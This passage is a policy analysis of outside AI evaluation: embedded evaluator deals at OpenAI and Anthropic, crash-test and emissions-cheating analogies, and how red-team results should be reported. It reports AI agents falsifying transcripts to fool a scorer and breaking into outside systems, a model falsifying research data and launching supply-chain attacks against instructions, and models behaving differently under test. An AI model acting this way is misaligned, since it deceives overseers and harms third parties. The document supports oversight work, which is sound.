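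The other three agreements, one with Transluce and two with METR, differ from these. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay in which its staff will examine how well OpenAI's tests detect deception and other bad behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. It can set its own priorities within limits agreed with OpenAI, and will see samples of the model at different stages and records from OpenAI's monitors. METR also has a preliminary agreement with OpenAI to test the company's monitoring.

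Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but a regulator should not count it as an independent audit.

### Did OpenAI keep its pledge?

Mowshowitz welcomes the four agreements and thinks OpenAI chose good partners, but says the agreements don't provide the employee-level access Altman promised. Their terms support this criticism. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

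Access to internal messages would often let auditors answer their most important question. If safety alerts went unread, for example, the messages might show whether everyone forgot about them or a manager told the team to ignore them.

NPR reports that if an OpenAI employee who is not on the list of approved staff approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with her. An employee with a serious worry might reasonably keep quiet as a result. Such a list also lets a company leave out the employees most critical of it, even if OpenAI has no intention of doing so.

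Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors can investigate, and notes that it gave each group different terms. OpenAI itself acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. (Mother Jones's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and they have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. OpenAI presents the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, which are less demanding than Altman's pledge.

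There are good reasons for some limits on access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of the company's computing power and training are commercially sensitive. Staff messages will also contain private matters and legal advice. Even Anthropic's agreement excludes model architecture.

The lack of a standard is a weaker excuse. It explains why a first agreement might be cautious, but Anthropic had no standard to follow a month earlier either, and it gave METR much more freedom. OpenAI may have had more to fear from publicity after the Hugging Face incident, but the incident also gave the public more reason to want an outside view. If OpenAI treats the pilot as preparation for wider access, it could still fulfill its pledge later.

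### What METR learned at Anthropic

On 5 November METR published a study for which it analysed internal data over about 11 weeks, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed Anthropic's researchers. The study shows that an evaluator can learn a lot from inside a company, but that little of it may reach the public. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the work started well before the embedded evaluator programme and was separate from it.

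METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain this. Its best guess was that AI was speeding up the research, ETV Bharat reports. METR also saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would significantly slow progress within the next 12 months, but warned that its view had changed during the study and that it might have missed something.

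An outsider with only published information could hardly have reached these conclusions, because it could not have seen how fast unreleased models were improving. But the public has to take most of the reasoning on trust. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

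The missing evidence matters more than usual because much of it had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might conclude from the same data that AI had contributed less, but no outsider can make that argument without seeing the data.

Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what drove the speedup would show rivals how to reproduce it and so worsen the risks that worried METR. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so it had a commercial interest in secrecy.

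His argument is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from a government official or a second evaluator who has promised to keep it confidential. Either could read all 100 pages and tell the public whether METR's conclusions follow from the evidence.

The new October agreement may prevent some of these redactions. For the November study, Anthropic could remove any non-public information. The new agreement limits removals to narrow categories, but CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes these as areas "such as" customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture. Evidence about the speed of research does not obviously belong in any of them. METR's first reports as an embedded evaluator should show how narrow the categories are.

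METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what deeper access adds. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of a February report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that revealed little about the overall risk. METR had seen some unpublished evidence through other projects, but did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report.

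For the August report, METR had a private version and extensive internal data, so it could now form its own view of the facts as well as criticise Anthropic's argument. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low. But it thought that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and that the public report understated how much research was accelerating. The review was more useful than a simple pass or fail because it supported the company's main conclusion and also corrected an important point.

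### Who pays the evaluators, and how many there are

METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its assessments, according to ETV Bharat. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, though AI companies give it free use of their models. METR uses these models for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so losing a company's goodwill would hurt its work. The $400,000 in credits for six days at OpenAI suggests how much METR could lose.

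Relying on donations also limits how far this approach can grow, because a legal duty to audit every frontier developer would need steady funding and donors can change their minds. A central fund like Gujarat's would be more dependable.

Some evaluators are businesses with other interests in the industry. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but a rule would still have to cover what happens when a developer offers to buy its evaluator.

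There are also very few evaluators. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared its evaluators to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks, and Krell replied that banks get teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience. He expects METR's six evaluators to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, but he still prefers the arrangement to none.

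Six people who cannot read everything can still test a claim about all of it if they are free to choose what to sample. The Hugging Face investigators checked only 100 of more than 60,000 messages, which was enough to judge whether their data were nearly complete. A small team that can look anywhere may therefore be more useful than a large one that sees only what managers select.

The small number of qualified evaluators is a bigger problem for the system as a whole. METR is working at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment it ran earlier in the year of the risks from AI agents at those two companies, Google and Meta. Its staff can compare companies in a way few others can. But if METR misses a risk, it may go unnoticed at several developers, and a regulator would struggle to find anyone equally qualified to check METR's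 work.

### Contract terms a regulator could require

Companies wrote or negotiated all of these terms for themselves. A regulator that wants dependable assessments could require every contract between a developer and an evaluator to include the following:

1. *The evaluator can extend the scope to related events.* OpenAI's choice of dates kept the Hugging Face investigators away from what had happened in training since May and from the later break-in at OpenAI itself.
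2. *The scope includes the company's safeguards and its response.* Otherwise an investigation can explain what the agents did without asking why the company failed to stop them.
3. *The evaluator can draw its own random samples from original records.* OpenAI selected the first 285 transcripts, and the investigators needed a much larger set to understand the incident.
4. *The company preserves models and protected copies of logs after a serious incident.* The investigators could not experiment on the main model, and some agents had falsified their transcripts. Evaluators should be able to test a preserved model in a secure setting.
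5. *The length of the assessment depends on the amount of material, and the evaluator can return.* The original plan for two days at OpenAI was far too short.
6. *The evaluator can use analysis tools from another developer, and people recheck a random sample of the results.* GPT-5.6 Sol made errors when it analysed an attack in which copies of it had taken part.
7. *Any employee can speak to the evaluator in private.* Apollo has to involve OpenAI if someone outside the approved list approaches it.
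8. *The evaluator can read internal messages about the systems it is assessing.* A company could filter out legal advice and personal matters, with an independent person to settle disputes. None of OpenAI's four assessors can read Slack.
9. *The contract gives a complete list of reasons for redaction, and the regulator receives the full report.* Anthropic's broad right to redact left the public unable to check most of METR's best evidence.
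10. *The evaluator can publish after a fixed period without the company's approval.* Ninety days might be long enough to repair most security holes. The period should not restart each time the company asks for changes.
11. *The report states what the evaluator asked for and did not get.* METR and Apollo both negotiated a right to explain such limits, and it costs a company very little to grant.
12. *The evaluator discloses all fees, free credits and offers of employment or purchase.* METR's credits and the reported interest in buying Goodfire would both count.
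13. *The company cannot end the evaluator's access because of an unwelcome finding.* The Hugging Face investigators admitted that the fear of discouraging future invitations had influenced their drafting.

A regulator with limited bargaining power should probably start with random sampling, private interviews and its own copy of the full report. These would let an evaluator find out if the other terms were too weak and tell someone who could change them.

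## What published safety tests have done for cars and other products

Cars that score well in published crash tests generally protect their drivers better in real crashes. It is harder to show that publication itself made cars safer. Car makers clearly redesign their cars to earn better scores, but they sometimes improve only the part that the test hits.

Two rating programmes supply most of the evidence. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) began in 1996 and now gives cars up to five stars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, rates cars good, acceptable, marginal or poor. Neither programme can ban a car. Governments require new cars to meet minimum standards, and makers that exceed them can earn better ratings.

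### How a crash-test programme works

Under Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025), whoever nominates a model pays for its tests, whether that is a Euro NCAP member organisation, the car's maker or another interested party. Makers often nominate their own cars, so they often pay for the tests, which looks like the arrangement that produced false pollution reports in Gujarat.

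But a car maker has much less control over the result than a Gujarat factory had. Euro NCAP decides whether to buy the cars anonymously from dealers, collect them from the factory or pick them at random from production, according to Euro NCAP's *Car safety testing*. The sponsor can normally choose the laboratory, but a brand must switch laboratories after three tests in a row at the same one.

The test car must also match the cars on sale. If inspectors find prototype parts in it, Euro NCAP requires a new test at the maker's expense. For the maker's next two models, it selects cars more strictly, such as by taking them from dealers' stock, and waits until at least a month after the first customers receive theirs. If the maker refuses to pay for the new test, Euro NCAP can pay for it and publicly report that it found prototype parts.

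A carmaker also cannot keep repeating a test until it gets a result it likes. After an unexpected failure, it can retest only if it has found the cause, will change its production line, and will repair the cars it has already made.

IIHS buys the cars it crashes from dealers, like any other customer (*About our tests*). It also accepts some tests that makers run themselves, for which it requires video, photographs, sensor readings from the dummies and damage measurements (*Verified manufacturer tests*, 2024). It accepts almost no tests from new makers with no record at the institute. IIHS destroys the detailed data after settling the rating, which protects the maker's secrets but prevents anyone else from checking the rating later.

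*IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes*, by Teoh and Lund, describes how engineers rate cars in IIHS's original side test. A 1,500-kilogram barrier, shaped like the front of a pickup or sports utility vehicle (SUV), hits the driver's side at 50 km/h. Two dummies the size of small women sit in the driver's seat and behind it. Engineers measure the likely injuries to each dummy's head and neck, torso, and pelvis and legs. They also check whether each dummy's head is protected from hard surfaces and how far the impact pushes in the car's side.

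Each result adds penalty points to the car's total, and a lower total is better. Suppose the car's structure is marginal (6 points), the driver's torso reading is acceptable (2), the rear passenger's torso reading is marginal (10), and both dummies have acceptable readings for the pelvis and legs (2 each). Everything else is good and adds none. The total is 22, which makes the car marginal. If the maker strengthened the structure enough to make it good, the total would fall to 16 and the car would be acceptable.

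If a rating simply added up test scores, a carmaker could offset a deadly weakness with good results elsewhere. IIHS prevents this by rating a car no better than marginal if either dummy has a poor reading for the head and neck or the torso. Since 2026, Euro NCAP has scored cars out of 100 in each of four areas: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and safety after a crash. Each star level requires a minimum score in every area, as *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* explains, so excellent automatic braking cannot make up for a weak car body.

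Makers respond to safety ratings mainly because they expect them to affect sales. The Rover 100 received one star out of four in 1997. Its sales collapsed and Rover withdrew it six months later, according to evo's *Euro NCAP turns 20*, while rivals with two stars stayed on sale.

Good ratings may help sales too. In IIHS's *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings*, Volvo dealers reported selling 41% more S60s in the week after IIHS published its results than in the week before. Subaru dealers reported selling 14% more Foresters, while Jeep dealers reported selling 2% fewer Patriots. These figures come from the dealers themselves and cover a very short period, and IIHS has an interest in showing that people use its ratings.

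In *Consumer Response to Vehicle Safety Ratings*, Cicchino (2015) looked at a later announcement about front crash prevention systems. Sales fell the following week at all the companies surveyed, but they fell less for models with a rated system than for Hyundai models. Without the comparison to Hyundai, the ratings might have seemed to discourage buyers.

### Whether better-rated cars protect people

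A safe car can have a bad record if its drivers crash at high speed. To account for this, Lie and Tingvall (2002), in *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?*, compared injuries to the two drivers in each two-car collision. Because both drivers were in the same crash, the comparison does not depend on how fast they were going.

The researchers used Swedish police reports from January 1994 to March 2000. For each star rating, they divided the number of drivers killed or severely injured in the rated cars by the number in the cars they collided with. A ratio below 1 means that drivers of the rated cars did better.

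Weight could still distort the result, because the heavier car in a collision slows down less violently. Lie and Tingvall estimated that a driver's risk changed by about 7% for every 100 kilograms, and adjusted the ratios to remove this effect.

| Euro NCAP rating | Drivers killed or severely injured in these cars | Drivers killed or severely injured in the other cars | Ratio | Ratio with the effect of weight removed |
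|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 754 | 816 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Two stars | 135 | 146 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Three stars | 127 | 208 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Four stars | 31 | 48 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Lie and Tingvall concluded that cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer than cars with two stars or no rating. Part of that gap arose because the three-star cars were unusually heavy. In the last column, the ratio for four-star cars is 29% lower than for unrated cars but only 21% lower than for two-star cars. The four-star figure is based on only 59 crashes. Minor injuries did not clearly differ by rating.

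Later research with the same method found that the risk of any injury was 10% lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars. The risk of a fatal or serious injury was 23% lower, and the risk of death was 68% lower, give or take 32 percentage points. Another study found no statistically significant link between Euro NCAP scores and deaths or severe injuries, but its estimates were so imprecise that they could hardly rule one out. In one comparison, drivers of worse-rated cars could have had anything from 80% lower to 70% higher odds of a serious head injury.

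American studies show larger differences in the types of crash that the tests imitate. *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (Farmer, 2005) examined IIHS's original frontal test, in which part of the car's front hits a barrier. In head-on crashes between rated vehicles, the odds of death were about 74% lower for the driver of a vehicle rated good than for the driver of one rated poor, though the data were compatible with anything from 28% to 91%. In two-vehicle crashes of all types, the estimate was 34%, which could have been due to chance. IIHS now puts the reduction at 46% for head-on crashes with a similar vehicle.

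Among drivers involved in left-side crashes, Teoh and Lund found 347 deaths per 100,000 in vehicles rated poor for driver protection, compared with 92 in vehicles rated good. After they adjusted for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight, the risk of death was 70% lower in vehicles rated good. All the vehicles had standard side airbags, so airbags alone cannot explain the difference. How well a vehicle's side resisted the impact in the test predicted deaths better than any measurement from the dummies.

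Vehicles rated good also had fewer deaths in types of crash that the side test was not designed for. This might mean that a stronger body helps in many crashes, as Teoh and Lund think, or that careful people tend to buy better-rated cars. The second explanation cannot easily account for the whole result, since the researchers counted deaths per crash as well as per car. Both researchers work for IIHS, so they were evaluating their employer's test.

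*Study Says Crash Tests Predict Driver Fatality Risk in Cars* (2007) reports research from Virginia Commonwealth University in which US government crash-test ratings generally matched the safety records of cars but not of trucks. A rating can therefore be useful for one group of products and misleading for another, even when both are tested the same way.

### Whether publication made cars safer

A link between ratings and injuries does not prove that publishing the ratings prevented any injuries. Lie and Tingvall point out that carmakers who already take safety seriously would generally do well in the tests. The ratings would then identify safer cars without having made them safer.

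Scores improved quickly after programmes began. In 2003, the first year of IIHS's side test, 17% of vehicles earned a good rating. By 2007 more than half did, and in 2010 every vehicle tested did. But makers had separately promised to install side airbags that protect the head, and new federal rules were coming.

The early history of Euro NCAP is also ambiguous. Leading makers attacked the first tests and claimed that four stars were "impossible", according to Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests*. The Volvo S40 proved them wrong five months later by earning four stars. But five months is very little time to redesign a car, so Volvo had probably done most of the work before the first results came out.

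The best evidence that tests change designs comes from the small overlap test, which IIHS introduced in 2012. In this test, a barrier hits only the outer 25% of the car's front, on the driver's side, and misses the main structure that normally absorbs a frontal crash. Thirteen makers changed the structure of 97 vehicles in response, and nearly three-quarters of these earned a good rating afterwards.

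IIHS then ran the same crash test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned good ratings for the driver. *Small overlap gap* (IIHS, 2016) reports that only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating for passenger protection. Three vehicles would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. The crash pushed in the RAV4's passenger side as much as 13 inches further than its driver's side, and the door came open.

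The Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 looked the same on both sides even after engineers removed the bumper covers, but their passenger sides were noticeably weaker. IIHS thinks the makers probably used a stronger or slightly thicker material only on the driver's side.

If car makers had just been getting better at safety in general, they would have had little reason to strengthen only one side of a car. The fact that some did is therefore strong evidence that the published test caused the changes, and it also shows how narrow such changes can be. More than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in the United States in 2014.

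IIHS had encouraged the makers to start with the driver's side, the side that is always occupied, if this meant they could improve more vehicles quickly, so they had not cheated. IIHS also repeated its older, wider frontal test on the passenger's side of two of the SUVs, and both did well. Becky Mueller, who led the research, explained that many cars are sold around the world and already face this test on that side in countries where people drive on the left.

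In 2017 IIHS introduced a passenger-side version of the small overlap test and soon required a good or acceptable result for its highest award. *IIHS Rates Five Small SUVs Good* (FenderBender, 2018) reports that by April 2018, five of seven small SUVs in a new round of tests had earned a good rating.

The redesigns probably saved some lives, but the effect was modest. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* (Teoh and Monfort, 2023) found that drivers of vehicles with a good driver-side rating were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than those in vehicles rated poor. This reduction is much smaller than the 70% for side crashes, perhaps because nearly all the vehicles already did well in the older frontal test. The study also counted all frontal crashes, including many of a kind that the small overlap test does not simulate.

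### How Volkswagen passed its emissions tests

A maker can also design a product to perform better in tests than in normal use. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that switched them to cleaner settings during official emissions tests. In these laboratory tests, a car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds and nobody turns the steering wheel, so the software could recognise a test from signs such as the steering position, the speed and how long the engine had been running. On the road, the software let the engine release far more nitrogen oxides, which harm people's lungs.

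Volkswagen used software to make its diesel cars pass laboratory emissions tests, so repeating those tests would not have revealed the cheating. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure exhaust gases with portable equipment while diesel cars drove on ordinary roads. The Volkswagens emitted many times the legal limit, though the same cars met it in the laboratory. California and federal regulators pressed Volkswagen to explain the gap. The company blamed technical problems for more than a year before it admitted in 2015 to using the software.

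The SUVs that protected drivers better than passengers did keep their drivers safer in real crashes, whereas Volkswagen's diesel cars met emissions limits only in the laboratory. To catch either problem, someone has to take a measurement that the maker did not prepare for and compare it with the official result. Regulators would need similar checks for AI models that can recognise when they are being tested.

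From 2026, Euro NCAP tests cars on public roads, instead of relying on a test track, to check whether they show the driver the correct speed limit, according to ETSC's *Euro NCAP* (2026).

### Publicity in workplaces, mines and restaurants

Studies of publicity in other fields come closer to isolating the effect of publication. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Matthew Johnson, who also co-wrote the study of federal workplace inspections, examined the American workplace safety agency's press releases about employers that broke safety rules. The agency had begun to issue one whenever a fine exceeded a certain amount. A company fined slightly more than that amount is much like a company fined slightly less, except that it gets the bad publicity.

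Johnson found that after a press release about violations at one workplace, inspectors recorded fewer violations at other nearby workplaces in the same industry, apparently because the publicity deterred companies that had not yet been caught. He estimated that one press release deterred as many violations as a large number of inspections.

Publishing safety records more prominently can improve safety even when the records are already public. A 2010 American law required mine owners listed on the stock market to include their safety violations in their financial reports. Anyone could already look these up on the regulator's website, but the reports put them in front of investors who would never have searched there. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners were covered by the law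 with other mines. Violations and injuries fell at the covered mines relative to the others. Productivity also fell somewhat, which suggests that the owners made real changes and did not just record fewer injuries.

The success of restaurant hygiene grades, the most famous example of successful disclosure, is much less certain. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display the grades in their windows in the late 1990s. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that hospital admissions for food poisoning then fell compared with the rest of California.

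*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) re-examined the case and found that a very large salmonella outbreak had struck southern California shortly before the grades appeared. Admissions would have fallen afterwards even without the grades, through regression to the mean, and they fell similarly in other southern counties that had not changed their grading. The original study used the wrong comparison group, the rest of the state, which the outbreak had not hit as hard.

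This seriously weakens the claim that hygiene grades prevented illness. It does not show that grades never work, and it does not affect the studies of workplaces and mines.

### When publication works

**Buyers must be able to compare the results.** Euro NCAP and IIHS run the same tests on different makers' cars, so a buyer can compare two family cars without trusting either company's advertising. But a crash into a fixed barrier is like a crash with a car of the same weight, so the ratings don't account for differences in weight. Lie and Tingvall's estimate implies that the driver of a car 300 kilograms lighter than average has about 23% more risk in a collision (1.07 × 1.07 × 1.07 = 1.225), whatever the car's star rating. Ratings that included weight would describe the buyer's own risk more accurately, but they might also encourage people to buy heavier cars, which are more dangerous to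 everyone else.

Somebody must be able to act on published test results. Euro NCAP says around 90% of new cars sold have a valid rating, so European buyers can usually reject a badly rated car for a better one. McCartt and Wells (2010) interviewed 928 drivers in the United States for *Consumer survey about vehicle choice*. More than three-quarters had seen safety ratings or information about them, and drivers ranked safety second only to quality and reliability. People may exaggerate in a survey how much they care about safety, but carmakers clearly believe that enough of them do care. Where the public has no direct choice, as with mines, the pressure has to come from investors, workers or officials.

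Safety tests have to change as cars improve. By 2016, most models had earned a good rating in IIHS's original frontal test for more than a decade, and no vehicle had earned a lower rating in over four years, so the test no longer helped buyers choose a car. IIHS has since replaced it with a version that also measures how well a car protects rear passengers. Euro NCAP updates its requirements every three years.

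Frequent changes to the tests make it harder to compare cars over time, because five stars may be easier to earn in one year than in another. Occasionally repeating an old test can help. For its twentieth anniversary, Euro NCAP crashed another Rover 100 alongside a modern Honda Jazz. The Rover did as badly as it had in 1997, while the Honda's body held up well.

Makers also need time to respond. Euro NCAP publishes its test methods in advance, which lets engineers design a better car but also lets them strengthen only the parts being tested. A sensible programme could keep its main tests stable for a few years and add a small number of surprise checks, such as hitting the other side of the car or measuring its exhaust on an ordinary road. If a car does much worse in these, the programme should publish that result beside the official rating.

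## Requiring AI developers to publish red-team results

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish the results of their most important safety tests, but only as summaries. These summaries may leave out who attacked the model, how long they tried or how often they succeeded. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of the law.

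### What the laws require

SB 53 uses the thresholds that Illinois later adopted for its audits. A company above the computing threshold is a frontier developer, and one that is also above the revenue threshold is a large frontier developer. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year and explain any material change within 30 days.

Red-team results belong in the *transparency report*, which a developer must publish by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer can include all this in its *system card*, the report published with a model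 that describes the developer's tests and safeguards.

The word "summaries" is loose enough that a company might well comply by writing that its staff tested the model for help with cyberattacks, found the risk acceptable and used no outside evaluators. The law does not strictly require red teaming, because the company's own framework determines which assessments it makes. As in Illinois, a developer can also leave out tests for harms below the catastrophic threshold. A model that the company uses only internally needs no public report, but every three months, or on another "reasonable" schedule that they propose, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use.

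Companies may redact trade secrets and security details, but they may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable at the time. The ban on misleading statements could limit selective reporting, because a developer that publishes its model's best result and omits a much worse one from the same test has arguably misled its readers, even if every sentence is true.

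Frontier developers must also report a *critical safety incident* to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The narrow definition covers harm from a catastrophe, and deaths or injuries caused by tampering with a model, stealing it or losing control of it. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

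The Hugging Face break-in would probably count only under the part about deception. The agents falsified records to fool a scorer, and the test was meant to measure hacking skill, not deception. But lawyers could dispute whether this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Drafters could cover such events by requiring a report whenever an agent enters an outside system without permission, whatever the damage.

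The public will learn little from these incident reports. They are exempt from public records requests, and from 2027 the office will produce only an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer that fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a misleading statement or breaks its own framework. The penalty clause does not cover smaller frontier developers, so a start-up above the computing threshold has to publish a report, but the act sets no fine if it doesn't.

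SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, as Singer and colleagues note in *Trust but Verify*. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers less time to report incidents than SB 53 does but, like SB 53, lets them decide how much detail about their tests to publish.

A company that signs the European Union's code of practice instead gives the European Commission's AI Office a *model report* on its riskiest models, covering the risks it assessed and the safeguards it chose. It has to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce those risks, and it can leave out commercial secrets and anything that would weaken its safeguards. The public may therefore see very little of what the regulator receives.

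### What a useful result contains

"The model resisted 99% of attacks" could describe a very safe model or a very easy test. To tell which, a reader needs at least six pieces of information:

1. *The version of the model.* Developers often change a model between testing and release.
2. *Which safeguards were on.* Turning filters off reveals what the model itself will do, and leaving them on reveals what a customer could make it do.
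3. *The testers' skill and time.* The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. But the time its testers needed to find a general method rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. A table that recorded only "bypassed" would have hidden the progress.
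4. *The number of attempts.*
5. *What counted as a success.* A model that begins to answer a forbidden question and then stops might pass one company's test and fail another's.
6. *What the developer fixed,* and whether anyone repeated the attack afterwards.

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026, when the model was its most capable public one. The card gives much of this information and is far more detailed than SB 53 requires.

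The card states clearly which safeguards were in place, but they differ from test to test. OpenAI tested the model without its product filters when measuring resistance to *jailbreaks*, which are requests written to get around a model's refusals. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems' resistance to attack, tested a version with safeguards on for *prompt injection*, in which instructions hidden in a web page or file redirect an agent. A reader who compared the two results without noticing this difference could badly misjudge which kind of attack was the greater danger.

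The entry on Apollo Research's tests comes closest to matching the list. Apollo examined a near-final version of Astra for three days and could read the model's chain of thought on two of them. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour it found substantial evidence either way, partly because it had so little time.

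OpenAI says it checks each new model against jailbreaks that testers found earlier. The card also has a change log, which lists, for example, a 22 September correction to Astra's scores on a set of health questions, made because OpenAI had set up the original test wrongly. A law could require such a log so that a company cannot quietly replace an embarrassing number.

AISI tested Astra before its release and published its own report on 28 September. The researchers placed the model in a simulated security exercise to see whether it would attack targets outside the exercise. They looked for a *supply chain attack*, which reaches victims through software they rely on. Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

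This account covers the version, the definition of success and the safeguards. AISI had turned off the filters designed to block such behaviour, so its result cannot show how well they work. A single percentage would not have shown that Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, but sometimes treated an automated reply as approval.

OpenAI's card gives a different figure for AISI's evaluation. It reports attacks in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The gap between 12% and 29.2% could come from different instructions, different versions of the model or a stricter definition of a completed attack, but readers cannot tell which from the percentages alone.

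AISI gave more of the necessary context when it tested whether models could take over a simulated company network. In December, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 per success, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that the newer model succeeded in all 12 runs and the older one in all 11 that it finished. AISI also disclosed that the network had no human defenders and that a set-up error had started the models further inside it than intended, which makes the result less dramatic but much easier to use.

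### Why the number of attempts matters

Suppose an attack succeeds 0.5% of the time. Each attempt fails with probability 0.995, so the chance of at least one success in 200 independent attempts is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.37 = 0.63

A developer could truthfully say that its model resists 99.5% of these attacks, even though an attacker who tried 200 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

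| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 10 attempts | In 200 attempts | In 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 63% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 87% | over 99.9% |

A perfect score has a similar problem. If the true success rate is 1%, 300 independent attempts will all fail with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So after 300 failed attempts, the true rate could still be about 1% at the usual 95% confidence. The same 3 ÷ *n* rule applies to a clean accident record. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 failed attempts in a row.

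In Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs. If Apollo had tested Astra only 100 times, as it did with GPT-5.6 Sol, the chance of seeing no falsification would have been 84% (0.9983¹⁰⁰), and the card might have reported a perfect score.

Real attempts are not always independent, because some targets are much weaker than others and human attackers learn from their failures. In Gray Swan's test, attackers who had 15 attempts at each scenario would succeed against Astra in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every scenario were equally difficult, 8.5% would imply a success rate of about 0.6% per attempt, and the figure would rise to 69% after 200 attempts. But if attackers always succeeded on the first attempt in those 8.5% of scenarios and never succeeded in the rest, the figure would stay at 8.5% however many attempts they made. OpenAI's card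 also gives results for 1 and 10 attempts, which helps readers judge which case is closer to the truth. A publication rule should require developers to report the success rate at several numbers of attempts.

### What public testing has found

Some of the best-known evidence comes from a large public competition that Gray Swan ran in 2025 with AISI's support. Participants attacked AI agents from several developers and got every agent to break its rules. A competition attracts more people, with more varied ideas, than a company could hire, but it measures what determined attackers can do rather than how often ordinary users run into problems.

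Agents have since become harder to redirect, at least with known attacks. Gray Swan's 2026 test of Astra used 1,810 attacks from competitions held earlier that year, before OpenAI released the model. The test therefore does not show what people could do after studying Astra.

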